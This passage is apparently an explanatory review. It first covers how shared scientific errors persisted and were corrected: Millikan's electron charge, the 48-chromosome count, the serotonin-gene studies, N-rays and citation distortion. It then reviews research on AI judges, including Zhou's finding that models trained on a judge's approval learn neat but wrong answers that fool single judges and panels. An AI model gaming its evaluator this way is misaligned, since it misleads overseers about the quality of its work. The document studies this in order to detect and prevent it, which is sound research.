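| 5 | 0.00006% | 7.8% | 12% |

The laboratories that didn't know what to expect disagreed more often. This fits Birge's rule, but the comparison isn't a clean test because these studies ranged from chemistry to toxicology and many were less precise. Publication dates give better evidence. *Not Normal* reports that physics measurements agree more closely when they were published close together in time. Medical results don't show this pattern. Expectations or common methods could explain the pattern in physics, and timing alone can't show which.

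Specialists had long known about the general problem. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden noted that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times their estimated errors. He thought the estimates were no more related to the real errors than "the neatness of the laboratory" was.

### Millikan's electron

Robert Millikan's oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge has become the standard example of scientists following one another. Millikan's value was a little too low, and in 1974 the physicist Richard Feynman said that each later value was slightly higher than the last. His explanation, which was close to Birge's, was that researchers looked for something wrong when they got a number well above Millikan's and didn't look so hard when they got one closer to his.

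The published values of the electron's charge show little gradual rise. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan reported 1.592 in 1913 and again in 1917. Physicists published few new precise measurements over the next decade. In 1928 Erik Bäcklin used X-rays and got about 1.599, but Birge's recommended value of 1929 was 1.591, slightly further from the modern value than Millikan's. By the mid-1930s, X-ray measurements gave about 1.602, which matches the modern value to three decimal places, and Birge adopted it in 1941. The record looks more like a long pause, then conflicting results from two methods, then a jump. Feynman may still have been right about how some researchers treated high results, but the values alone don't show it.

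Millikan's error came mainly from using too low a value for the viscosity of air, its resistance to flow. He needed the viscosity to calculate each drop's size from how fast it fell. The calculated charge is proportional to the viscosity raised to the power 3/2, so a viscosity 0.4% too low makes the charge 0.6% too low, which was about the size of the error. Measuring more drops couldn't have revealed this, since he used the same viscosity for every drop.

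Sources disagree widely about how large Millikan's error was relative to his uncertainty. Henrion and Fischhoff put it at three standard deviations, while *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) puts it at roughly 14 standard errors. Both describe the same 0.6% error. Millikan stated an overall uncertainty of about 0.2%, which gives three. The larger figure implies an uncertainty of about 0.04%, presumably from the scatter among his drops, which doesn't include the error in the viscosity. The 2024 paper also blames Millikan for leaving out drops he considered outliers. According to Jeng, Millikan's notebooks show that he discarded a few drops only because their charges were too far from the value he believed, although he told readers that he had reported every drop from 60 days of work. This was worse than Birge's rule, but the viscosity explains the error in his average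 much better.

The X-ray method also shows how a wrong value can spread to apparently separate measurements. Physicists first measured X-ray wavelengths with crystals. They needed the distance between a crystal's layers of atoms, which depended on how many atoms it contained, and they calculated that number from Millikan's charge. If they had then used those wavelengths to work out the charge, they would have recovered his value, much as the watchmaker in Zanzibar recovered the captain's time. They avoided this circularity by measuring wavelengths with a ruled grating, a surface with fine lines scratched at a known spacing.

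### Forty-eight chromosomes

In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes. He had counted them in thin slices of testicular tissue, where they were crowded and sometimes overlapped. Two years earlier he had been less sure, writing that he had found only 46 in his clearest cells. Other biologists compared their own counts with his and also reported 48, and textbooks repeated the number for decades.

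Poor preparations made the mistake easy, but they don't fully explain why it lasted. In 1952 T. C. Hsu published a method that spreads chromosomes apart by swelling cells in a weak salt solution. Hsu could see the chromosomes far better than Painter had, and still reported 48.

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden, combined a similar solution with colchicine, a drug that stops cells in the middle of dividing. In 1956 they reported 46 chromosomes in lung cells from four embryos. They added that colleagues studying fetal liver cells had earlier counted 46 repeatedly, but had suspended their work because they couldn't find all 48. Those colleagues had treated a correct result as a failure of their method, and nobody outside the laboratory heard about it. Charles Ford and John Hamerton confirmed the new number within the year, and biologists accepted it quickly.

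### A gene for depression

The gene SLC6A4 carries instructions for the serotonin transporter, a protein that returns the chemical messenger serotonin to nerve cells. People have short or long versions of a nearby stretch of DNA that affects how active the gene is. In 1996 researchers reported that people with a short version scored higher on anxiety-related traits. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues followed 847 New Zealanders and reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. The Atlantic reported in 2019 that researchers had published at least 450 papers on the gene.

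Most of these studies had samples too small to detect the tiny effects that single genes usually have on depression. Researchers could also choose whether to measure recent stress or childhood abuse, whether to use diagnoses of depression or questionnaire scores, and whether to include everyone or only women. If a gene has no effect and a team tests 20 combinations of these choices, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Another team might get a positive result from a different combination and describe it as support for the first. A team that registers its analysis in advance can't choose the combination after seeing the results.

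Contrary evidence appeared fairly early. In 2009 Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with about 14,000 people and found no sign that the gene changed the effect of stress. Two years later, Katja Karg and colleagues pooled 54 studies using a different method and concluded that it did. Both sides had a large body of evidence, but they disagreed about which studies to include.

In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that researchers had often linked to depression, including this one, using new samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people instead of the old studies. They used several definitions of depression and tested for interactions with stress and trauma. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than genes that nobody had suspected. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so even the smallest of these samples had less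 than an eighth of the random error of a sample of 847.

Large databases often measure stress and depression crudely, and the test could have missed an effect limited to one rare kind of stress. But the early studies reported large effects in ordinary samples, and Border and colleagues would very probably have detected those.

### N-rays

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after his city, Nancy. Observers detected the rays by sitting in a dark room and judging whether a faint light became brighter, or where faint lines appeared on a white surface. According to Jeng, 100 scientists and doctors across France produced roughly 300 papers on N-rays from 1903 to 1906.

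Anyone who stares at a pale surface in the dark for long enough will start to see spots and lines, so an observer who knew where a line should be could easily find it there. Many researchers, especially abroad, reported seeing nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. In the dark, he secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays, and the observers went on reporting the same lines. Wood published this about 18 months after Blondlot's first announcement. French papers continued for a year or two, which is probably why Jeng says scientists took several years to reject the rays.

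### How citations turned repetition into support

N-ray researchers made their own observations, but scientists can also add to the apparent support for a claim without making any. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced how this happened with a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibers.

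Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them. Ten of the papers contained the main experimental evidence. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories. In these three, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibers, and the rest had five or fewer out of the thousands in a typical tissue sample.

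The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Poor quality doesn't seem to explain why the critical papers were cited so rarely, since no paper tried to refute them. Two of the six came from the laboratory that had produced the supportive results, and one of those two was never cited again by the laboratory's members.

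Review articles then multiplied the apparent support. If four reviews cite one experiment and 20 later papers cite all four reviews, 80 citation chains run from the later papers through the reviews to that one experiment. In Greenberg's network, 220,553 such chains supported the claim and 28 supported the critical view, and 95% of all chains ran through four reviews by one research group. Later papers also cited some hypotheses as facts, such as the proposal in early papers that β amyloid might build up before other damage appeared.

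Greenberg then built a simulated network in which every author who cited supportive evidence also cited the critical evidence available at the time. In that network, five of the six critical papers became as central as the supportive ones. This is good evidence that selective citation produced the apparent consensus. It doesn't show that the claim is false, and Greenberg did no experiments to test it. He classified the citations himself, though a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

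Others have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of studies about surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In that network, 51 follow-up studies cited one another heavily, but only two citations went to an article that questioned whether the operation works. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces claims about irrigation, food and water through thousands of documents to check for citation chains that end in a document that gives no source or doesn't make the claim.

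### Why some corrections came faster

To correct a shared error, someone has to produce strong evidence against it, and then most specialists have to accept that evidence. The dates in the table are partly a matter of judgment, especially the dates of acceptance.

| Case | Shared error | Strong contrary evidence | Years until it appeared | Further years until most accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
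| Speed of light | About 17 km/s too low | New laboratory methods and radar, from 1947 | 12 | About 5 |
| Electron charge | 0.6% too low | X-rays, 1928 | 15 | About 7 |
| Human chromosomes | 48 instead of 46 | Better preparations, 1956 | 33 | About 1 |
| Serotonin-transporter gene | An effect that large samples don't find | Pooled studies, 2009 | 13 | About 10 |
| N-rays | Rays that don't exist | The missing prism, 1904 | 1.5 | About 2 |

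Biologists took longest to find good evidence about the chromosome number, but they accepted it fastest because anyone with a microscope could repeat Tjio and Levan's preparation and count the chromosomes. The evidence about the serotonin-transporter gene appeared much sooner, but it came from statistical summaries, and critics could dispute which studies to include. Few groups had enough data to settle the matter with a new test. How long an error lasts depends partly on how easily a doubter can check the answer without relying on anyone else's judgment.

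How scientists respond when they fail to get the expected result also matters. Physicists who couldn't see N-rays said so publicly, so Wood had reason to be suspicious before he arrived. The biologists who counted 46 chromosomes blamed their own work, and Barnett revised a good measurement into a bad one. Birge's rule has the same effect, because it keeps conflicting results out of print until someone has corrected them.

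The number of people who agreed was a poor guide to whether they were right. About 100 people investigated N-rays and hundreds of papers covered the serotonin-transporter gene, while Aslakson and Camplair each corrected the speed of light with one set of distances. Surveyors had measured some of those distances on the ground, and the X-ray gratings had lines at a known spacing, so in both cases the new evidence didn't depend on the value in dispute. Wood's trick was independent in a different way, because he changed the one thing that should have changed the result. Five cases from different fields are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but they all fit the view that scientists correct an error once they have evidence the error could not have influenced.

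### Errors that nobody has exposed

All five errors are famous because somebody found them. An error that every specialist still shares can't appear on such a list, so the list probably makes correction look faster and more reliable than it is.

Suppose scientists hold 100 false beliefs. Fifty are easy to expose, with a 5% chance each year, and 50 are hard, with a 0.1% chance. After 50 years, scientists will have exposed about 46 of the easy ones and two of the hard ones. A historian who studied those 48 would find that correction took about 16 years on average, and might expect the rest to be corrected soon. But 48 of the 52 remaining errors would be hard ones, and at the same rate most of those would last for centuries.

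The list is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out cases where scientists agreed and were right. For example, biologists have agreed since 1956 that humans have 46 chromosomes, and that agreement is now as well founded as any in biology. The five failures on the list therefore can't show how often scientific agreement is mistaken, just as Laudan's twelve abandoned theories couldn't show how often successful theories are false.

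A complete series of values for one constant avoids some of this bias, since nobody picked the values for being wrong. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) plots the recommended values of the Planck constant since 1941. The values came closer together and their uncertainties shrank fairly steadily, but several times the value jumped by more than the stated uncertainties allowed. The plot fits Peirce's expectation that measurements will converge, but the jumps show that scientists at any one time may be further from the answer than they think. Even this series can reveal only the errors that later measurements corrected.

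## Whether an AI judge stays reliable when answers are trained to please it

Researchers can test an AI judge on questions with known answers, hiding those answers from both the model and the judge, and check whether the answers the judge prefers are becoming more accurate. They don't have to wait for better measurements, as historians did to learn how wrong the accepted speed of light was.

### Training on the judge's approval

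Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran such a test on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of language models. The questions were school maths problems with whole-number answers. In each of two rounds, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. The same model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. Zhou then trained the model on preference pairs, each with one passing and one failing answer to the same problem. As a hidden check, Zhou compared the model's answers to 1,319 other problems with the correct answers.

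Zhou also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Averaged over three runs, the version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) answered 21% of the test problems correctly before training, and the judge passed 72% of its answers. After training, the judge passed 94%, but only 20% were correct. In runs with five rounds of training, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

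Before training, 209 of every 1,000 answers were right and 791 were wrong. The judge passed about 201 of the right answers and 515 of the wrong ones. After training, only 202 of every 1,000 answers were right, but the judge passed 938, so it passed at least 736 of the 798 wrong answers (92%).

The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers that had passed before, so the model hadn't just learned to pad its answers. The biased judge in the earlier worked model improved the loop's answers at first, but this judge never raised accuracy noticeably.

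### How large the gap can get

Let A be the model's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and M the share of right answers that it fails. The pass rate P is then

P = A(1 − M) + (1 − A)F

Subtracting A from both sides gives the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth:

P − A = (1 − A)F − AM

The gap can't be more than 1 − A, because F can't be more than 1 and AM can't be less than 0. Before training, A was 0.209, F was 0.651 and M was 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. If the judge had passed everything, the gap would have been 0.79.

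| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, school maths, no reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8 billion parameters, school maths, no reasoning | 32% | 68 | 62 |
| 4 billion parameters, school maths, with reasoning | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| 4 billion parameters, questions about common misconceptions | 89% | 11 | −4 |

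Most of the bound that Zhou presents as a falsifiable prediction is arithmetic. No judge can pass more than 100% of answers, so the gap can't exceed the share that are wrong. The only empirical part is the assumption that training doesn't lower accuracy, which lets Zhou calculate the limit in advance. The actual gap may be smaller than this limit.

The gap was small for the model that could reason because it gave few wrong answers, not because its judge was good. After training, that judge still passed 54% of the wrong answers it saw. On questions that nobody can answer well yet, such a loop would probably start with low accuracy, so a judge this lenient could pass many wrong answers.

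### A control with the answer key

Zhou repeated the training with the same data and method, but rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge approved. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than one point. In the matching run that rewarded approval, the pass rate rose by 14 points. This is good evidence that rewarding approval inflated the pass rate, and that the training method alone did not.

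But even with perfect rewards, this training raised accuracy by only three points, so the judge can't be the only reason accuracy stayed flat in the main experiment. The experiment clearly shows that a judge can become less reliable as a model trains on its verdicts, but it is a weaker test of how much a model could learn from them.

### Why a panel of judges also failed

A judge from another company might notice the errors. Zhou gave the trained model's answers to several judges that were not used in its training, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

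| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| The first Qwen judge, Llama and Gemma, if all three agree | 44% | 55% |

The figures come from the panel's best run of three. On average, the panel passed 65% of wrong answers after training.

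Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then passes 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, three judges would all pass a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But they tend to be fooled by the same answers, so the figure is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the rate at which all three pass a wrong answer rises to 73%.

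Majority voting has the same weakness, and so does any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never hurts it. Zhou proves that no such rule can reliably reject the answers that every judge finds highly plausible.

In the actual experiment, however, shared errors explain only part of the panel's failure. Three independent judges with these error rates would have passed 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. The panel passed 55%, so shared errors added about eight points. Most of the failure came from each judge being too lenient individually. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone, which passed 57%.

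When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share passed by a larger Qwen judge, which Zhou had kept out of training, also rose, from 56% to 85%. Checking with a judge from outside the training loop therefore isn't enough if that judge has the same weaknesses as the panel.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer if it was unsure. The judge still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to pass the model's answer only if the two matched. The judge could see the model's answer throughout, but it passed only 1.2% of the wrong ones.

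A judge that works independently can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so it can't pass wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes. This judge made mistakes about 7% of the time. When Zhou merely told it to recompute the answer, it passed wrong answers ten times as often as that, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdict, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

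Part of the improvement may instead come from extra computation. The ordinary judge had to fit its whole reply into 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), with the score before the explanation. In a later experiment with Gemma, the judge that worked out its own answers had 2,048 tokens and could reason before scoring. A cleaner test would give both judges the same room to reason.

Zhou then trained the model using rewards from a judge that solved the problems without seeing the model's answers. This judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers, so the inflation disappeared, but accuracy stayed about the same.

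The later experiment also showed that inflation isn't inevitable. Zhou trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts in five runs, each with a different random seed. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and didn't rise in the other two.

Having the judge answer first helps only if it can solve the problem. In another test, a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. Zhou selected the programs that a judge approved of, without training the model. When the small model judged its own work, choosing from 16 programs instead of taking one widened the gap between the judge's approval and the truth from 20 points to 59. The share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Making a larger judge, with 8 billion parameters, answer first reduced its gap from 38 points to 23. Answering first widened the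 small judge's gap slightly, from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

In the school maths experiment, the judge could solve 93% of the problems when it worked them out itself, whereas the model it was judging, which answered without reasoning, got about 20% right. Making the judge answer first gave Zhou a nearly complete answer key. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about judges that can work out the answer but don't do so unprompted, though it provides little evidence about questions the judge can't answer.

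### Models that judge their own revisions

Zhou's judges gave each answer a separate verdict, while the models in Stroganov's experiment had to decide whether a new version of their own instructions was better than the old one, and when to stop revising. Each of the six models did three runs with no assigned goal, three with the goal of making itself happier, and three with the goal of making itself better, for 54 runs in all. Most runs allowed up to 20 revisions.

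The table shows how many runs each model chose to end. It also includes the full results of the blind comparison of old and new instructions, which covered only the runs about becoming better.

| Model | Runs it ended itself | New version preferred | Old version preferred | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
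| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The two Claude models look best, but most of their wins came from the first revision, when they replaced empty instructions with written ones. They mostly stopped revising early, so only six comparisons involved later revisions. Two favored the new version, two favored the old and two were undecided. The results therefore don't show that the Claude models could keep improving themselves.

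Models that stopped earlier tended to be more selective. Claude Opus discarded 72% of its drafts, and GPT-4o discarded 4%. Grok-4 once added little more than the words "health literacy" to its instructions and described the result as "a genuine step forward". In the 631 notes explaining their decisions in the runs about becoming better, the models never mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, although a model can give quite different answers to the same question.

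As Stroganov notes, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that AI judges can also favor their own output. A loop with such a judge could reject a better answer from outside and keep its own.

### Comparisons that did find better answers

Karlekar and colleagues also had a model compare its own answers, but in their search the answers did improve, from 57% correct to 94%. In each round, the model received six earlier solutions with their estimated scores and wrote 12 new ones. The program then used most of its comparisons on solutions that still had a chance of being the best.

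Using the same kind of comparison to pick the best of many independent solutions gave accuracy at least 20 points lower than the full method. The gain therefore depended on writing new solutions based on good earlier ones, not on better selection alone.

The gain was smaller on 99 programming problems. The method solved 37% of them, over 12 points more than the other methods that revised answers repeatedly. But all of these methods could use the results of a few public tests for each problem, so this experiment had a partial answer key.

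The multiple-choice maths problems had no such tests, so they are better evidence that a model's own comparisons can lead to the truth. The format probably helped the judge. If two solutions choose different options, at most one can be right, and the judge can look for the step where they diverge. An open question may have many wrong answers that look equally good.

The model's parameters also stayed fixed during the search, so it could find a solution that fooled the judge on one problem but couldn't learn from hundreds of problems what tends to fool the judge. Fixed parameters don't give complete protection, because selection alone produced a large gap in Zhou's programming test. Karlekar and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't report how often the judge favored a wrong solution over a right one, so the size of any similar gap in their search is unknown.

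### A judge that stayed close to the truth

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe a judge that stayed fairly accurate while a model trained on its scores. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge, which has about 26 billion parameters. Given a problem and an answer, the judge estimates the probability that the answer is right. It is meant to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right.

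The judge considers each answer twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the researchers average the two probabilities. They then adjust the average, p, with a formula:

Score = σ(1.036 × ln(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This lowers an estimate of 80% to 71%, and one of 50% to 36%. The researchers chose the two constants using 1,024 answers already known to be right or wrong, which came from four other models. They kept the constants fixed during training, and the judge never saw the correct answers to the training problems.

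They used the scores to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition-style maths problems for 100 steps, with 256 new answers in each step. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model with random rewards, with an answer key, and with an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model as the calibrated judge.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
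| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training on the judge's scores gave almost the same improvement as training on the answer key. Random rewards didn't help as much, so the improvement wasn't something any training would have produced. Throughout the 100 steps, the judge's average score stayed four to six points below the share of correct answers, so the model didn't learn to inflate it.

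The ordinary judge's scores didn't become inflated either, and stayed about 9 to 13 points too low, so the experiment can't show that the new judge's special design prevented inflation. The researchers had calibrated the ordinary judge on the same 1,024 answers, so the experiment also can't show what would have happened without labelled answers. Both judges were about 15 times larger than the model they were training, and Agnihotri and Kapoor accept that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak model.

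A second experiment used 1,758 problems that the small model usually got wrong. Only 17% of its training answers were right, so Zhou's bound would allow a gap of up to 83 points between the judge's average score and the true accuracy. The judge's average score was 28%, a gap of only 11 points. It judged 9% to 10% of the wrong answers to be correct, and that share didn't grow over 50 steps. Low accuracy therefore doesn't by itself create a large gap.

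The small model still improved, to 74.1% on the test problems, compared with 75.3% for a copy trained with the answer key. The researchers did only one run with each reward, and this difference is small enough to be due to chance. A longer run might also expose weaknesses in the judge that did not appear in 100 steps.

### When examples and comparisons are both unreliable

In both training experiments, the model could already do the task to some extent. If a task is hard enough, people may be unreliable at both writing example answers and comparing answers. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) imitated this situation by having a small model supervise a larger one. The small model wrote the examples, and a second version of it chose between the larger model's answers.

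The larger model learned to do better than the examples it had copied, on school maths, database queries and following instructions safely. But further training on the small model's comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger model worse. The same training helped when it used correct comparisons instead, even though the examples were still poor.

They trace the failure to a trade-off in preference training, which usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A weak penalty let the model exploit the judge's mistakes, while a strong one kept it from changing enough to unlearn the errors it had copied from the examples.

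The researchers got better results when they used the same unreliable comparisons to repair the training examples. They split the examples into two halves and trained a separate model on each. Each model then wrote new answers to the questions in the half it hadn't seen, and the unreliable judge compared these with the originals. In each round, the researchers replaced up to 15% of the examples with new answers that the judge preferred, then trained a fresh model on the result. This method beat preference training in all four tests. Performance fell when they replaced examples without using the judge, so even its unreliable comparisons carried useful information.

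Starting afresh lets the next model learn from the repaired examples without inheriting the previous model's habits. It also limits how far any one model can adapt to the judge.

Ye and colleagues write that the examples will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, but this is true only if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones. Suppose that exactly one answer is right in each of 100 pairs, and the judge picks it 60% of the time. About 60 of the chosen answers will be right, which is an improvement if 50 of the old answers were right but a loss if 70 were. As the examples improve, the judge has to become more accurate to avoid making them worse.

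The researchers also tested the method on people, who had one to two minutes to write each example and up to a minute for each comparison. Here too, repairing the examples worked better than preference training. But people could have answered these ordinary questions well with more time, so the test doesn't show what happens when the subject is beyond them.

### What separated success from failure

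The judge's size and training matter mainly because they affect how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The next table shows the share of approved answers that were right, calculated from the reported error rates. For the calibrated judge, a score above 50% counts as approval, although the researchers used the score itself as the reward.

| Judge | Model's accuracy | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approved answers that were right |
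|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's ordinary judge, before training | 21% | 96% | 65% | 28% |
| The same judge, after training | 20% | 96% | 91% | 21% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, hard problems | 17% | 65% | 9–10% | about 58% |
| Zhou's judge, solving each problem itself | 20% | 97% | 1% | 95% |

Even before training began, nearly three quarters of the answers that Zhou's ordinary judge approved were wrong, so a model trained to get its approval would mostly learn to give wrong answers. The calibrated judge rejected a third of the right answers but approved far fewer wrong ones, which matters more when most answers are wrong.

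Developers can measure these rates before they start, using a few hundred answers they have checked by other means. They also need to repeat the measurement during training, because Zhou's judge got worse as the model learned to please it.

A judge also does better when its verdict depends partly on something independent of the answer it is judging. Zhou's judge used its own solution, and the programs were judged using a set of tests. Ye and colleagues got a weaker form of independence by having each model answer only questions it hadn't trained on. The multiple-choice search succeeded without any of these safeguards, so such independence isn't always necessary, but it probably matters more when a model trains for a long time against one judge.

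All the studies that measured accuracy used tasks with checkable results. The remedies are harder to apply to other tasks. A judge can write down a number and see whether an answer matches it, but it can't check a moral essay this way, because two good essays on the same question won't match word for word. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a list of criteria first, but hasn't tested this. A judge that committed to a conclusion instead would reject well-argued cases for other conclusions, and the graders on Bentham's Bulldog's ladder are supposed to reward those cases.

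Even in maths, a judge that passes only answers matching its own will reject the right answer whenever its own is wrong. It can train a weaker model up towards its own level, but it can't recognize an answer better than its own. To train a model beyond that level, the loop has to let the judge accept answers that differ from its own, which is how Zhou's judge was fooled.

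## Whether self-training adds ability or only brings out what was there

Even a judge that never makes a mistake can only choose among the answers a model produces. Self-training can make the model give the right answer more often if it already does so sometimes, but if it never does, better judging won't help, and the training has to lead the model to new answers in some other way. Researchers disagree about how often training does this. Some of the relevant theory is older than today's language models and concerns learners who can learn only from one another.

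### What a chain of learners converges to

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how a language changes as each generation learns it from the one before. In their model of this process, called iterated learning, each learner sees some data, forms a belief about what produced them, and uses that belief to produce data for the next learner. All the learners start with the same prior and update it by the rules of probability. Each then adopts one hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to that hypothesis's updated probability.

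Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis. The data that started the chain have no lasting effect, except in special cases where the chain gets stuck.

For example, suppose an urn is either 90% white or 10% white, and every learner starts 60% sure that it is mostly white. The first learner sees one ball from the real urn and adopts a hypothesis. She then invents a draw from an urn of that kind and shows it to the second learner, who does the same for the third. After seeing a white ball, a learner gives "mostly white" a probability of 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. After a black ball, the probability is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or 14%.

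| Learner | Chance of believing "mostly white" if it is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 85% | 22% |
| 2nd | 76% | 36% |
| 3rd | 70% | 45% |
| 5th | 64% | 54% |
| 10th | 60% | 59% |

The difference between the two columns is the only information left about the real urn, and it shrinks by 37% with each learner. The chain settles at 60% because learners who believe "mostly white" 60% of the time invent white balls 58% of the time, as the prior predicts. The next learner then believes "mostly white" with probability 0.58 × 93% + 0.42 × 14%, which is 60% again.

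Passing on more data only slows the loss. If each learner invents five draws instead of one, it takes about 100 learners to lose as much as seven did before. Changing how learners choose a hypothesis changes the end point. If each one adopts the more probable hypothesis, the chain in this example ends up at 50% for any prior between 10% and 90%. With a prior above 90%, every learner believes "mostly white" whatever she sees. In either case, the real urn still doesn't affect the outcome.

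*Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) tested the theory on chains of people. Each person after the first learned how one quantity depends on another from the previous person's answers. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the answers settled within four generations on an upward-sloping straight line, whatever the first person had been shown.

Language models are not ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them exactly. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites evidence that learners that adjust in small steps, as neural networks do, behave similarly. This behavior seems to require only that each learner learns imperfectly and then imperfectly reproduces what it learned.

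### Keeping outside data in the loop

The result changes if learners keep getting information from the world. Suppose each learner in the urn example sees one fresh ball from the real urn as well as her predecessor's invented one. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that a learner believes the opposite now settles at 24% instead of 60%. With five fresh balls each, it settles at about 1%. Nearly all of this accuracy comes from the fresh balls, since a person who saw only those would be wrong about 22% of the time with one ball and about 2% with five. In this example, outside data keep information about the real urn from being lost along the chain, but the learners hardly build on one another's knowledge.

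*Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) found a similar effect in people. Participants learned made-up words for 36 squares that differed in size and brightness, then named the squares for the next participant. The first participant in each chain learned randomly assigned words. When the sizes fell into two clusters, the words came to distinguish small squares from large ones within 20 participants. When the brightnesses fell into two clusters, the words came to distinguish dark squares from light ones. Nobody corrected the participants, but all of them saw the squares. Each condition had only two chains, though both gave the same result.

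When developers train each new model on the previous model's output, the models can lose information, starting with rare things. AI researchers call this model collapse, and work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024. If a fact appears in one text out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained on that sample can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained on its output.

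In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that developers can avoid much of the damage by adding the new texts to the old ones instead of replacing them. Suppose, for example, that the first model estimates an average from a batch of real data, and each model generates an equally large batch around its estimate for later models to use. If each model uses only the newest batch, the errors add up, and after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first model. If each model uses all the batches so far, the kth batch has a weight of only 1/k, so it adds 1/k² of the first model's squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error stays below this limit even though real data make up only 1% of all the data by the hundredth generation.

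Collapse is therefore a risk of careless copying, not an inevitable result of training on model output. Unlike the chains above, most self-training also selects outputs before the next round. Selection can matter a great deal. In a study described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, languages degenerated when learners only passed them on, but developed a useful structure when learners also had to use them to communicate.

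### What the guarantee for self-rewarding training covers

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model writes answers, scores them itself and learns from the scores. Early experiments reported large gains, but nobody had proved why the method should work. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for the method.

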